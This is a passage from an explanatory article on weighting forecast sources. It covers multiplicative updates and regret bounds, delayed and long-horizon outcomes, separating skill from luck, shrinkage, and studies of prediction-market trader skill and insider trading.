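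new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

It then rescales the weights so they add up to one. The loss can be any score where lower is better, such as the Brier score. The learning rate, η, sets how far one outcome moves the weights. If η is zero, the result is always the equal-weight average. If η is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the source with the best record so far.

### The link to Bayes' rule

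Suppose the loss is the negative logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability the source gave to what happened. If η is 1, exp(−η × loss) equals p. The update is then Bayes' rule, with each weight treated as the probability that its source is the one to believe.

For example, one source says 80% and another says 50% on each of three events, and all three happen:

| Outcomes known | Weight of the 80% source | Weight of the 50% source | Combined forecast for the next event |
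|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% | 71.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 74.1% |

The better source has 72% of the weight while the third outcome is pending and 80% after all three outcomes arrive. A learning rate of ½ would change the weights more slowly, giving the better source 67% after three outcomes.

Bayes' rule assumes that one source is right throughout, so the weight concentrates on a single source. If the two sources each repeat their own forecast for 20 events and 16 of them happen, the first source ends with 98% of the weight. That is a good result if the second source has nothing to add, but a bad one if a blend would have been more accurate than either. A source that gives 0% to something that happens permanently loses all its weight.

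### What the guarantee promises

*Regret* is the combination's total loss minus the total loss of the source that turned out best. For N sources, T questions and losses between 0 and 1, Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, give the bound

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term comes from starting without knowing which source is best, and the second comes from overreacting to individual outcomes. The bound is smallest when η makes the two terms equal, which gives √(T ln N / 2). This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent designed to mislead the rule. No rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(T ln N).

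With 10 sources, the bound on total regret is 10.7 for 100 questions and 34 for 1,000. The bound on regret per question falls from 0.107 to 0.034, and approaches zero as the number of questions grows. But 10.7 is large for 100 questions, because a source that always answers 50% has a total Brier score of only 25.

Some scores allow much better bounds. For the Brier score, Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, proved that a method can keep total regret to at most ln N, however many questions there are, and that no method can guarantee less. They use Brier's original score, which is twice the (p − x)² version, so the limit for the (p − x)² version is half of ln N, or 1.15 for 10 sources. Their method uses a learning rate of 1 on the original scale and combines the forecasts with a formula slightly different from the weighted average.

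They tested it on odds from eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and from four bookmakers for 10,087 tennis matches. Its total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, although some bookmakers were poor and the best one kept changing in the football data. The gap was a fair way below its theoretical limit for football and close to the limit for tennis.

The guarantee is only relative, so if every source is bad, the combination can be just as bad. It also doesn't cover the equal-weight average, which often beats the best single source. Some methods have a guarantee that does. *Sequential model aggregation for production forecasting* (Deswarte, Gervais and colleagues, 2019) combines simulations of an oil reservoir by ridge regression, which chooses the weights that would have fitted past outcomes best, with a penalty for large weights. In the long run, the average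 squared error of this method is almost as low as that of the best fixed set of weights, which does at least as well as equal weights. However, the bound on the difference grows roughly with the square of the number of sources, so with many sources the guarantee needs far more outcomes to be useful.

### Wealth as weight

A prediction market can carry out the same update without anyone calculating weights. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. Take a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and has a price of m dollars. A trader who believes the probability is p, and thinks the contract is cheap, stakes this share of her wealth on it:

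(p − m) / (1 − m)

A trader who thinks it is overpriced stakes (m − p)/m on the other side. The bets balance when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs.

Suppose the two sources above are traders with $50 each, and the price is 65 cents. The first trader stakes 43% of her money, or $21.43, and buys 33 contracts. The second stakes 23% of his, or $11.54, on the other side. If the event happens, she has $61.54 and he has $38.46. Their shares of the combined $100, 62% and 38%, are the weights from Bayes' rule.

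This happens because each trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m when the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) when it doesn't. This rule also gives a short proof of the regret bound for the logarithmic score. If a trader starts with a share w of all the money, and the market's total loss exceeds hers by R, her share becomes w × exp(R). A share can't exceed 1, so R is at most ln(1/w), which is about 4.6 for a trader who starts with 1% of the money.

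Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders who never changed their minds. The price still followed the observed frequency of the event very closely, because money moved from inaccurate traders to accurate ones.

In real markets, money need not reflect past accuracy. A newcomer who deposits a million dollars has a lot of influence and no track record, and few people follow the Kelly rule exactly. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) studied 353 million trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and found that political prices on both were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the problem was worse for trades of more than 100 contracts, which gives some reason to doubt that money tracks accuracy. Le measures the bias with a slope, which is roughly the power to which the odds implied by a price must be raised to match how often events happened, so a slope of 1 means that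 prices were right. In politics, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for those of more than 100. If there is no other bias, a price of 70 cents means a 73% chance in a single-contract trade and an 81% chance in a large one.

For sports, there was practically no difference between large and small trades. On Polymarket, the difference for politics was smaller and could have been due to chance once Le allowed for many trades being in the same contract.

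These results are evidence against the idea that prices are more accurate when more money changes hands. They are weaker evidence that rich traders lack skill, because Le's data cover trades rather than traders, and every trade has two sides. When a contract with an 81% chance of paying out sells for 70 cents, the buyer gains on average what the seller loses. Studies that follow individual Polymarket accounts test skill more directly.

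### When outcomes are late

The simplest way to handle a late outcome is to leave the weights alone until it arrives. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the weights end up the same as if the outcome had been on time. The delay harms only the forecasts made in the meantime, which use out-of-date weights. The relevant measure of delay is therefore the number of forecasts made before the outcome arrives, rather than the number of days.

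Under Bayes' rule, waiting for an outcome also doesn't bias the weights. In the example, the better source has 72% of the weight while the third outcome is pending. Its weight will rise to 80% if the event happens and fall to 51% if it doesn't. The combined forecast for the event is 71.6%, so the source's expected weight after the outcome is still 72%, and there is no reason to adjust it in advance.

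Knowing how much the forecast depends on the missing outcome may still be useful. Deswarte and colleagues had to forecast oil production far ahead without new measurements along the way. They calculated the weights for every plausible continuation of the measurements and reported the resulting range of forecasts. In the example, the forecast for a fourth event would range from 65% to 74%, depending on the outcome of the third.

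Korotin and colleagues prove that, when losses lie between 0 and 1, setting weights using only the outcomes known so far adds η/4 times the total delay to the regret bound. Here η is the learning rate, and the total delay is the sum of the delays on all the questions. Because the added term grows with η, the learning rate should be lower when outcomes arrive late.

The other classic method, which Weinberger and Ordentlich proposed in 2002, runs several copies of the rule in turn. Suppose someone makes a forecast every month, and makes two more before the first outcome arrives. One copy handles January, April, July and October, a second starts in February and a third in March. By the time a copy has to make another forecast, its previous outcome is known, so each copy works without any delay. If the delay is d forecasts, this takes d + 1 copies. If the regret bound without delay is f(T), the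 new bound is

(d + 1) × f(T / (d + 1))

because each copy answers only its share of the questions. With 10 sources, 1,000 questions and a delay of nine forecasts, the bounds are:

| Method | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| No delay | 34 |
| Ten copies taking turns | 107 |
| One set of weights, updated as outcomes arrive | 148 |

The copies have the better bound here, but they waste information because each copy is updated only on the outcomes of the events it forecast. If the 80% and 50% sources continue as before, every event happens, and the delay is two forecasts, then four outcomes are known by the seventh event. A single set of weights uses all four and gives the better source a weight of 87%. The copy used for the seventh event has been updated on only two of them and gives that source 72%.

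This matters most when there are few forecasts. In *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021) combined forecasts of temperature and rainfall two to six weeks ahead. A typical year has only 26 such forecasts, and several go out before the first outcome arrives. With three copies, each would learn from fewer than nine outcomes a year.

Their own method keeps one set of weights and fills in a guess for each pending loss, such as the source's average loss so far. Good guesses reduce the cost of delay, and bad ones leave the worst-case regret growing no faster than usual. In the two-source example, such a guess would give the better source 80% before the third outcome arrived. If the event then didn't happen, the correct weight would be only 51%. So the guesses help only if losses are fairly predictable. (A proxy score, computed from other sources' answers,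 could also serve as the guess.)

### Whether delay multiplies regret or adds to it

How much delay increases regret depends heavily on how outcomes arise. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies regret if outcomes can follow any pattern, including one chosen by an adversary, but only adds to it if outcomes are independent random draws.

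Delay multiplies regret when questions share an answer. Suppose the delay is nine forecasts, and outcomes change only once every ten questions. All ten forecasts are due before the first outcome arrives, so any mistake is repeated ten times, and a thousand questions contain only a hundred separate pieces of evidence. This multiplies the general regret bound by about √10. For the logarithmic score, regret without delay is at most ln N for N sources. The copies method multiplies that limit by ten, which raises it from 2.3 to 23 for 10 sources.

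When outcomes are independent, delay only postpones learning. Suppose a forecaster follows one of two sources at a time, and the worse source loses 0.05 more per question on average. If the forecaster is never waiting for more than nine outcomes at once, the delay adds at most 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 to the bound on expected regret, even over a million questions.

Most real questions fall somewhere between independent outcomes and the hostile case. Football matches on the same afternoon are nearly independent, and Vovk and Zhdanov's results looked the same when they updated the weights only after all the simultaneous matches had ended. Forecasts of the same recession by ten different measures are much closer to the hostile case.

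Delays also vary from question to question. Joulani and colleagues extend the copies method by starting a new copy only when all the existing ones are waiting for an outcome. The extra loss from delay then depends on the largest number of outcomes outstanding at once, which can be far smaller than the longest delay. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which the first outcome takes almost the whole period to arrive and all the others arrive immediately, so only one outcome is ever missing despite the long delay.

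The delay term in their general bound grows with the square root of the total delay. They also show that ignoring a few questions with very long delays can help. Suppose 10 questions out of 1,000 have an average delay of 500 forecasts and the rest have none. The total delay is 5,000, so the delay term is about 71, ignoring constants. Skipping those 10 questions reduces it to 10.

### Delays without limit

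All these bounds become useless if delays keep growing. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied this case in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* because they wanted to use the results of smaller computations to predict the results of ones too large to run.

A series of fair coins illustrates the problem with late outcomes. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and they see how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The best forecast is always 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always says 100% heads scores 0 when a coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails.

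The latest coin always accounts for about 90% of the predictions so far. If it lands heads, the gambler's average loss is at most about 0.10, well below the honest forecaster's 0.25, whatever happened before. If it lands tails, the gambler's average loss is at least 0.90. A rule that weights sources by total loss will therefore keep shifting weight between the two.

If a second gambler always says tails, no forecaster can keep average regret close to zero. After each coin, one of the gamblers has been correct on 90% of all forecasts so far. A forecaster could keep up with both only by favoring the correct side of every coin, which it can't do reliably because the coins are fair. The honest forecaster has high regret even though nobody could have done better with the same information, so regret is the wrong measure of skill here.

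The same gamble works in ordinary forecasting contests. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 answering many questions about US politics in 2025. This person could pick a winner of the 2024 presidential election and answer every question as if that candidate had won. With an even chance of being right, the gambler is more likely to finish first than a forecaster who allows for both results.

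Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing sources on only a few of their forecasts. For each pair of sources, their algorithm, EvOp, works roughly as follows:

1. Find a question on which the two sources clearly disagree.
2. Ignore all other questions until its outcome is known.
3. Find the next question on which they disagree, and repeat.
4. Add up the differences in loss on the chosen questions.

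EvOp then scores each source by its worst result against any rival, with small adjustments, and follows the source whose worst result is best. In the coin example, EvOp counts one prediction per coin. The gambler's average loss is 0.5 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the gap between their total losses grows with every coin.

If some source makes the best possible use of the available information, and all its questions eventually resolve, EvOp's forecasts converge to that source's. There is no such guarantee if the best source is good but not optimal. Convergence is also extremely slow. The honest forecaster's expected lead after n coins is 0.25n, and luck typically shifts it by about 0.5√n, so it takes 16 coins for the lead to reach twice the typical effect of luck. By then the forecasters have made more than a quadrillion predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues say EvOp is not a practical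 algorithm.

The idea behind it is still useful on a smaller scale. If a hundred pending forecasts all depend on the same election, counting them as one test protects the weights from forecasters who gamble on the result. But this would throw away 99% of the evidence if the forecasts were independent.

### Sources that are sometimes silent

Most sources skip some questions, and a careless version of the multiplicative rule rewards them for skipping. Suppose A, B and C each start with a third of the weight. A says 80%, B says 50% and C says nothing. The combined forecast from A and B is 65%, and the event happens.

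| Treatment of C's silence | A's new weight | B's new weight | C's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| A forecast of 50% | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| The combined forecast of 65% | 41% | 26% | 33% |

The first treatment gives C a logarithmic loss of zero, the score for a perfect forecast, so C gains weight without making a forecast. The second reduces C's weight for a forecast it never made. The third leaves C's weight unchanged, just as a trader who accepts the market price and places no bet keeps the same amount of money.

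Beygelzimer and colleagues also cover sources that are only partly confident. A trader who stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount has the same effect as one who mixes 20% of her own belief with 80% of the market price, and her wealth changes by a fifth as much as it would with a full Kelly bet. A specialist can therefore gain weight on the questions she knows about and hold it steady on the rest.

When sources skip questions, EvOp compares two sources only on questions that both answered. This is also fair, but it doesn't work for sources with no questions in common.

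### Skill that changes

The basic rule counts old outcomes as much as recent ones. Suppose one source gives a probability of 80% and another gives 50% for each of 20 events, all of which happen. If the sources then swap forecasts, the second needs another 20 such events to match the first's weight.

A method called Fixed Share solves this by redistributing a small part of the weight after every update. If the part is α, then

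weight for the next question = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/N

With α at 5%, the first source has about 94% of the weight when the swap comes, and the second overtakes it after five events. But the first source's weight could never have exceeded about 94%, even if it had stayed better indefinitely. Korotin and colleagues analyse a version in which α shrinks as the record grows and each change of best source adds about (ln N + ln T)/η to the regret bound.

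Under Fixed Share, the order of outcomes matters, so a late outcome can't simply be multiplied into the current weights when it arrives. Korotin and colleagues insert the outcome at the date of the forecast and recalculate all the weights since. A forecast from 2020 that resolves in 2026 is then evidence about the source's skill in 2020, and it has a smaller effect on the current weights.

A market of cautious traders also gives older outcomes less weight, without being designed to. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, and the price behaved as if each past outcome counted 4% less with every round. The true probability was constant there, so discounting older outcomes only made the price noisier.

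If a source's claims take five years to resolve, even the newest evidence of its accuracy comes from claims it made five years ago. A rule that heavily discounts old evidence would leave almost nothing on which to base the source's weight.

### Why delay favours quick claims

Suppose two sources are equally good, and each resolved claim multiplies a source's weight by 1.05. After a year, one source has 50 outcomes because its claims resolve within a week, and the other has none because its claims take five years. The first source's weight has grown from 1% to about 11%, while the second's is still about 1%. This gap reflects only how much evidence has arrived, but it affects the combined opinion as if it were a difference in skill. Skipping questions with long delays makes this worse, because the second source then never gets any credit.

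A more serious bias arises when the date of resolution depends on the answer. A claim that something will happen within ten years can come true early, but it can't fail until the ten years are over. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The traveller can already know the answer only if it is yes. They found that a forecaster could work out the answers in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one set used to test AI forecasters, and at least 10% in another.

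The effect on weights can be extreme. Suppose 100 claims have a ten-year deadline, and 20 of them come true, two each year. Source A gives every claim a 90% chance, and source B gives every claim a 20% chance, which is correct on average.

| Claims scored | A's average Brier score | B's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The 6 resolved after three years | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| All 100 after ten years | 0.65 | 0.16 |

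After three years, Bayes' rule would give A more than 99.9% of the weight, although A is by far the worse forecaster.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by now. For track records, this means leaving out all 100 claims until the deadline, including those that have already come true. Until then, it is fairest to keep the weight of a source with pending claims unchanged, as if it had not made them.

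This removes the bias towards claims that come true early, but sources with quick claims still gain weight faster. One remedy is to keep separate weights for short-range and long-range questions, so that sources compete only with others whose claims take about as long to resolve. Le's results suggest that the two kinds of question differ. Sports prices on Kalshi were close to correct in the last two days before a contract closed, with slopes between 0.90 and 1.10, but the slope was 1.74 for trades more than a month ahead. A good record on next week's matches may therefore be little help in judging forecasts for next season. The drawback of separate weights is that the long-range ones will stay close to equal for years, because few outcomes will have arrived to change them.

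## Telling skill from luck in a short record

Many sources have short records because outcomes arrive late, and a short record can look impressive by luck. Suppose 1,000 sources each answer ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin. Each has an 11 in 1,024 chance of getting at least nine right, so about 11 of them will. The chance that at least one gets all ten right is 62%. Someone who saw only the best records could mistake these sources for experts.

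### Why the top of a leaderboard is partly luck

Most real groups include some skilled sources. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 sources are right 70% of the time and the other 950 guess. After ten questions, about seven of the skilled sources and ten of the guessers will have at least nine right answers. A skilled source is 14 times as likely to score that high, but there are 19 times as many guessers, so guessers make up most of the top scorers.

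On the next ten questions, that group will average about 58%, down from more than 90%. Its members are as skilled as before, but they reached the top partly through luck, which won't carry over to the new questions. About 43 of the 50 good sources are further down the leaderboard.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The p-value of a record is the probability that a guesser would do at least as well. If every source with a p-value below 5% counts as skilled, up to one guesser in 20 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of sources, which keeps the chance of accepting even one guesser below 5%. For 1,000 sources, the threshold is 0.005%. Ten right out of ten has a p-value of 0.1%, so no source could pass on ten questions, and even a source that made no mistakes would need 15.

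The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It accepts some guessers but limits their expected share of the accepted sources, for example to 10%. It ranks the p-values from the smallest upwards, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 10% × k/1,000, and accepts the first k sources. If each of the 1,000 sources had answered 100 questions, the rules would give roughly these results:

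| Rule | Right answers needed | Skilled sources accepted (of 50) | Guessers accepted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, no correction | 59 | 50 | 42 |
| Bonferroni | 70 | 27 | 0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 64 | 46 | 3 |

For weighting opinions, the third rule is usually the best, because three guessers among 49 sources do little harm to an average. The second is better if a single false positive would be serious, as when a platform accuses a trader of cheating.

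The number of sources that pass a significance test can also show how many are skilled, even when it doesn't show which ones. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) studied Polymarket accounts that bet on when events would happen. Of the 13,241 accounts with timing profits on at least five groups of related contracts, 7.8% had a timing profit that was significant at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce about 5%. If every skilled account passed, the skilled share would be (7.8 − 5)/95, or 2.9%. The paper estimates that it is between 1.4% and 3.8%, so at least half of the accounts that passed were probably lucky. For bets on whether an event would happen, the paper estimates that almost no account was skilled.

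### Shrinkage

A threshold divides sources into two groups, but setting weights requires an estimate of each source's skill. Shrinkage provides one by combining the record with a *prior*, which describes what to expect from a source before seeing any of its results. A simple way to express a prior is as a number of imaginary answers. If it is worth ten right and ten wrong, then

estimated accuracy = (right answers + 10) / (all answers + 20)

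| Record | Raw accuracy | Log-odds weight from raw accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight from estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 2.20 | 63% | 0.55 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 1.39 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | infinite | 67% | 0.69 |
| No answers yet | – | – | 50% | 0 |

On raw accuracy, the source with nine out of ten correct gets 1.6 times the weight of the source with 80 out of 100. After shrinkage, the source with the longer record gets twice the weight of the other. This is because ten real answers make up only a third of the estimate when the prior is worth 20 answers, while 100 make up five sixths. Shrinkage also removes the infinite weight that the log-odds formula gives to a perfect record.

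The same idea works for probability forecasts. If a source has beaten the crowd's Brier score by some average margin over n questions, the estimate of its true margin is

n / (n + k) × average margin

when the average source in the group has a margin of zero. Here k is the variance of a source's margin from question to question, divided by the variance of true skill between sources. If the standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.03, k is 44. A source then needs 44 resolved questions before its own record counts for as much as the group average.

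### Estimating the prior from the group

The prior can be estimated from the spread of records in the group. Suppose every source has answered 20 questions and the average accuracy is 50%. If they were all guessing, their records would have a standard deviation of 11.2 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 15.4 points, the variance is nearly twice what luck would produce, so about half of it comes from differences in skill. A 20-question record should then get half the weight in the estimate, which is the same as using a prior equivalent to ten right and ten wrong answers.

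If the actual spread is no larger than luck would produce, the data provide no evidence that skill differs. Every skill estimate then shrinks to the group average, so all sources get equal weight. The calculation should include sources that did badly or gave up, since leaving them out makes the group look better than it is.

The best estimate also depends on the shape of the prior. In the group of 50 skilled sources and 950 guessers, the best estimate for a source with nine right out of ten is 58%. For a source with 80 right out of 100 it is 70%, because nobody in that group is better than that. *The Cross-Section of Investing Skill* (Sastry, 2012) found that skill among mutual fund managers is fat-tailed, so exceptional managers are more common than a bell curve would suggest. A bell-curve prior would pull estimates of their skill too far toward the average. By modelling the actual distribution,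 Sastry forecast performance much better than standard methods did. Choosing the best tenth of funds this way would have improved an investor's risk-adjusted return by 2% a year.

### How many outcomes it takes

Some of the best evidence on how quickly forecasting skill shows comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a second IARPA tournament, held in 2018 and 2019. SAGE, one of its research teams, tested volunteers on reasoning, numeracy, thinking style and political knowledge before they made any forecasts. The tests took 51 minutes on average. In the first season, the team studied 326 volunteers who forecast on 188 geopolitical questions. Test results, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variation in their accuracy.

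The team then estimated each forecaster's ability from the first 10 questions to resolve, the first 20, and so on up to 80, and used the estimates to predict accuracy on the other 108. After only 20 questions had resolved, past performance, which included how active a forecaster had been, predicted later accuracy better than the tests did. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than estimated ability did, partly because people who often update their forecasts tend to be more accurate.

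After 80 questions, the predictions were fairly good, but their accuracy depended on how ability was measured. The model that used an item-response estimate, adjusted for the time left before each question resolved, explained 57% of the differences between forecasters. A model that used a simple average, adjusted only for question difficulty, explained 34%. Both models also included activity, test results and demographics, so past accuracy accounts for only part of these percentages.

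These figures count questions resolved on the platform, not questions each person answered. The volunteers answered 14 of the 188 questions on average, so many had probably answered only a few of the first 20. A few outcomes per person can reveal differences across hundreds of people but leave any one person's skill very uncertain. When SAGE penalised models for complexity, adding past performance didn't clearly help until 60 questions had resolved.

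The second season used 547 paid online workers and 398 questions. Learning was slower, with the best model explaining 35% of the differences after 80 questions and 53% after 200. Education was a useful predictor among the volunteers but not among these workers, perhaps because only 11% of them had a degree. The team also cut the tests from 106 items to 36 without losing much predictive power.

Tests are therefore most useful for setting the prior. A new source with strong numerical reasoning could start with an estimated accuracy above the group average, and its own results would gradually replace that estimate. (A proxy score is another possible starting point.)

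### Skilled accounts on Polymarket

Prediction markets offer much longer records than tournaments do. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets and polls are equally effective at identifying elite forecasters. Polymarket's transactions are public, so researchers can follow every account, although one person may use several. In 2026, Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues at London Business School and Yale tested 1.72 million accounts, using $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes how their test works:

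1. Take all of an account's trades, keeping the same contracts, prices, sizes and times.
2. For each event, toss a coin to decide whether to leave the account's trades as they were or reverse them, so that purchases become sales.
3. Add up the profit, and repeat the simulation 10,000 times.
4. Call the account skilled if fewer than 5% of the simulated profits are as high as the real one.

Each event gets a single coin toss because buying both "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" amounts to one bet. The researchers require at least ten events because skill can't be reliably distinguished from luck with fewer.

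Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled. Another 29% made money without passing the test for skill. The researchers call these "lucky winners", and about 60% of them lost money on a separate set of events. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest earners passed the test, so ranking accounts by profit would have found few skilled ones.

The 3.14% doesn't prove much on its own, since a 5% threshold can let through one unskilled account in 20. Repeating the test gives stronger evidence. Gómez-Cram and colleagues classified accounts on one set of events, then tested them on another randomly chosen set. Of the accounts that passed the first time, 44% passed again. If all of them had been lucky, only about 5% would have passed a well-calibrated second test.

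However, under the test as Nechepurenko describes it, an account can count as skilled just for habitually buying favourites. Suppose an account buys ten contracts at 90 cents, and each has exactly a 90% chance of paying out. The account has no skill, but there is a 35% chance that all ten bets win. Reversing a winning bet turns its profit into a loss, so only one simulation in 1,024 would match the account's real profit, and the account would count as skilled. If it kept buying favourites, it could easily pass the second test as well.

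Such habits are common. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that accounts that had often bought contracts at 90 cents or more tended to keep doing so, yet earned less on them than other buyers did. Some of the 44% may therefore reflect a lasting betting style, but style probably doesn't explain all of it, because the skilled accounts' trades also predicted the next change in price. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram adds that these accounts react to news as soon as it arrives.

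The 44% is much higher than the corresponding figure for mutual funds, about 10%. Nechepurenko attributes the 10% figure to published studies, while The Jerusalem Post describes it as the result of a parallel test. *Individual Stock Picking Skills in Active Mutual Funds* found that ranking funds by their previous 24 months is a poor guide to later performance, because such short histories have little power to separate skill from luck.

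Studies using other methods have found more skill among fund managers. *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* simulated how well the luckiest managers in a large field would do, and concluded that a sizable minority really pick stocks well. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015) measured skill by how much money a fund extracts from the market, and found differences that lasted up to ten years. The gap between 44% and 10% therefore doesn't show that skill is four times as persistent on Polymarket.

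### Bets that share an outcome

Related bets make a record look longer than it is, which also distorts p-values. If ten bets at 50 cents all depend on one election, the chance of winning them all by luck is one in two, not one in 1,024.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that traders who had made between two and ten trades bought at prices that implied a 48.9% chance of winning, but won 54.9% of the time. Over 174,445 positions, that difference would be 53 standard errors if the positions were independent. But the paper points out that one election isn't enough to tell whether traders who bought the winning side were skilled or lucky.

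Grouping related bets can change the sign of a result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3 cents per dollar when each contract counted equally. When they grouped related contracts and counted each event equally, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar.

In the conference paper *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2027) measured how much damage ignoring links between events can do. They simulated accounts under various conditions and applied a stricter version of the Benjamini–Hochberg method that remains valid when tests depend on each other. Between 0.4% and 0.6% of discoveries were false when the test correctly allowed for the links, compared with 12.5% to 39.4% when it ignored them, because correcting for the number of accounts does not fix p-values that are already wrong.

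In real data nobody knows exactly which events are linked, so a practical test will probably do worse than the first figure. Jia and Sun also don't say how many real accounts pass. Their test is better suited to judging traders who buy favourites, because each bet can have its own chance of winning. If that chance is the market price, ten successful purchases at 90 cents have a p-value of 0.35 instead of 0.001.

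Links between events also affect the 44% figure. Gómez-Cram and colleagues divided events at random, so two events that depended on the same election could land on opposite sides of the split. A trader who bet on the winner in both would then appear to have succeeded twice.

### Whether profits last

Jia and Sun tested whether profits persisted from week to week in 1,101 accounts, which they had chosen partly for recent profits. After a profitable week, the odds of another profitable week were 2.63 times as high as after a week without profit. Using the previous week's result lowered the Brier score of their predictions from 0.2493 to 0.2306.

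Much of this improvement came from weeks with a profit of exactly zero. An account that made nothing because it didn't trade may well be inactive the next week too, which makes "no profit" an easy prediction. Without those cases, the score improved only from 0.2480 to 0.2459. The weekly figures also include changes in the value of open bets, so a single bet can produce a profit in two consecutive weeks.

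In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that traders' performance persisted modestly from month to month. They warn that this may reflect sample selection instead of skill. For example, if losing traders tend to give up, the accounts with long records will mostly be ones that started well.

| Comparison | Evidence of persistence |
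|---|---|
| Two random sets of events | 44% of accounts classified as skilled passed again |
| Earlier and later timing bets | 22.5% of accounts that passed on the earlier bets passed on the later ones, against 9.0% of other accounts |
| One week and the next | Odds of a profit 2.63 times as high, but little improvement in prediction without zero-profit weeks |
| One month and the next | Modest, and possibly due to sample selection |

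The comparison in the second row, from *Whether Is Not When*, is closer to how a weighting rule works than the random split is, because a rule always uses old outcomes to weight new opinions. The lower figure of 22.5% is still well above 9.0%, so a good record contains some information. But the paper also found that the skilled accounts' trades added no information beyond current prices for predicting whether an event would happen within days, so giving those accounts extra weight on that question would not have helped someone who could already see the price.

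All three studies of Polymarket profits find that a small minority makes most or much of the money, and all three give reasons not to treat profit as proof of skill. Gómez-Cram and colleagues are the most confident that some traders have lasting skill. Jia and Sun find weak persistence over a few weeks, and Akey and colleagues doubt that even the modest persistence they find is skill. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies measure different things. For example, an account can pass the coin-toss test repeatedly and still have many losing weeks.

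Traders can also profit from things other than forecasting. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post offers and wait for others to accept them. A trader who buys at 58 cents and sells at 60 makes money without knowing whether the event will happen. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) reports that the top 0.1% of traders take about half of all gains, and that both the biggest winners and the biggest losers trade by posting offers. Their profit is therefore a poor basis for weighting their opinions.

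### Copying successful traders

Jia and Sun also used real money to follow profitable accounts. In October 2026, their program made 20 purchases of about $1 each within five minutes of the original trades. It spent $20.36 and lost $3.04.

This trial is too small to show whether copying works. If the bets were independent and cost 60 cents per contract, luck alone would typically move the total by about $3.65 in either direction. The accounts also didn't have to meet all of Jia and Sun's criteria for a good record. Worse prices explain little of the loss, because followers paid an average of only 0.6 cents more per contract than the original traders, which would be about 1% of the stake at a price of 60 cents.

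In a larger simulation, 283 purchases gained a total of $44.18 on $693.46. One bet on the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earned $56.07, so the rest lost $11.89 overall. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the strategy was successful.

### Inside information

A good record can also come from access to secret information. Nechepurenko points out that the coin-toss test can't distinguish between a sports bettor who follows injury news, a weather modeller and an official with classified information. The test also pools sports, politics and cryptocurrency, which take very different knowledge to predict correctly.

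Gómez-Cram and colleagues' test misses people who use inside information only once, because they don't trade in enough events. In January 2026, three accounts made a total of $626,484 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, shortly before a US military operation captured him. The test classified all three as lucky winners. One of them had made $409,882, and US prosecutors later charged a soldier with using classified information to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. Nechepurenko does not say that the account was the soldier's.

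In another suspicious case, reported by Mitts and Ofir in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, six new accounts earned about $1.2 million by betting on a US strike on Iran in the hours before it happened in February 2026. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, which it treats as a sign of insider trading. Many of those bets may have depended on the same few operations, so the rate could be less remarkable than it looks.

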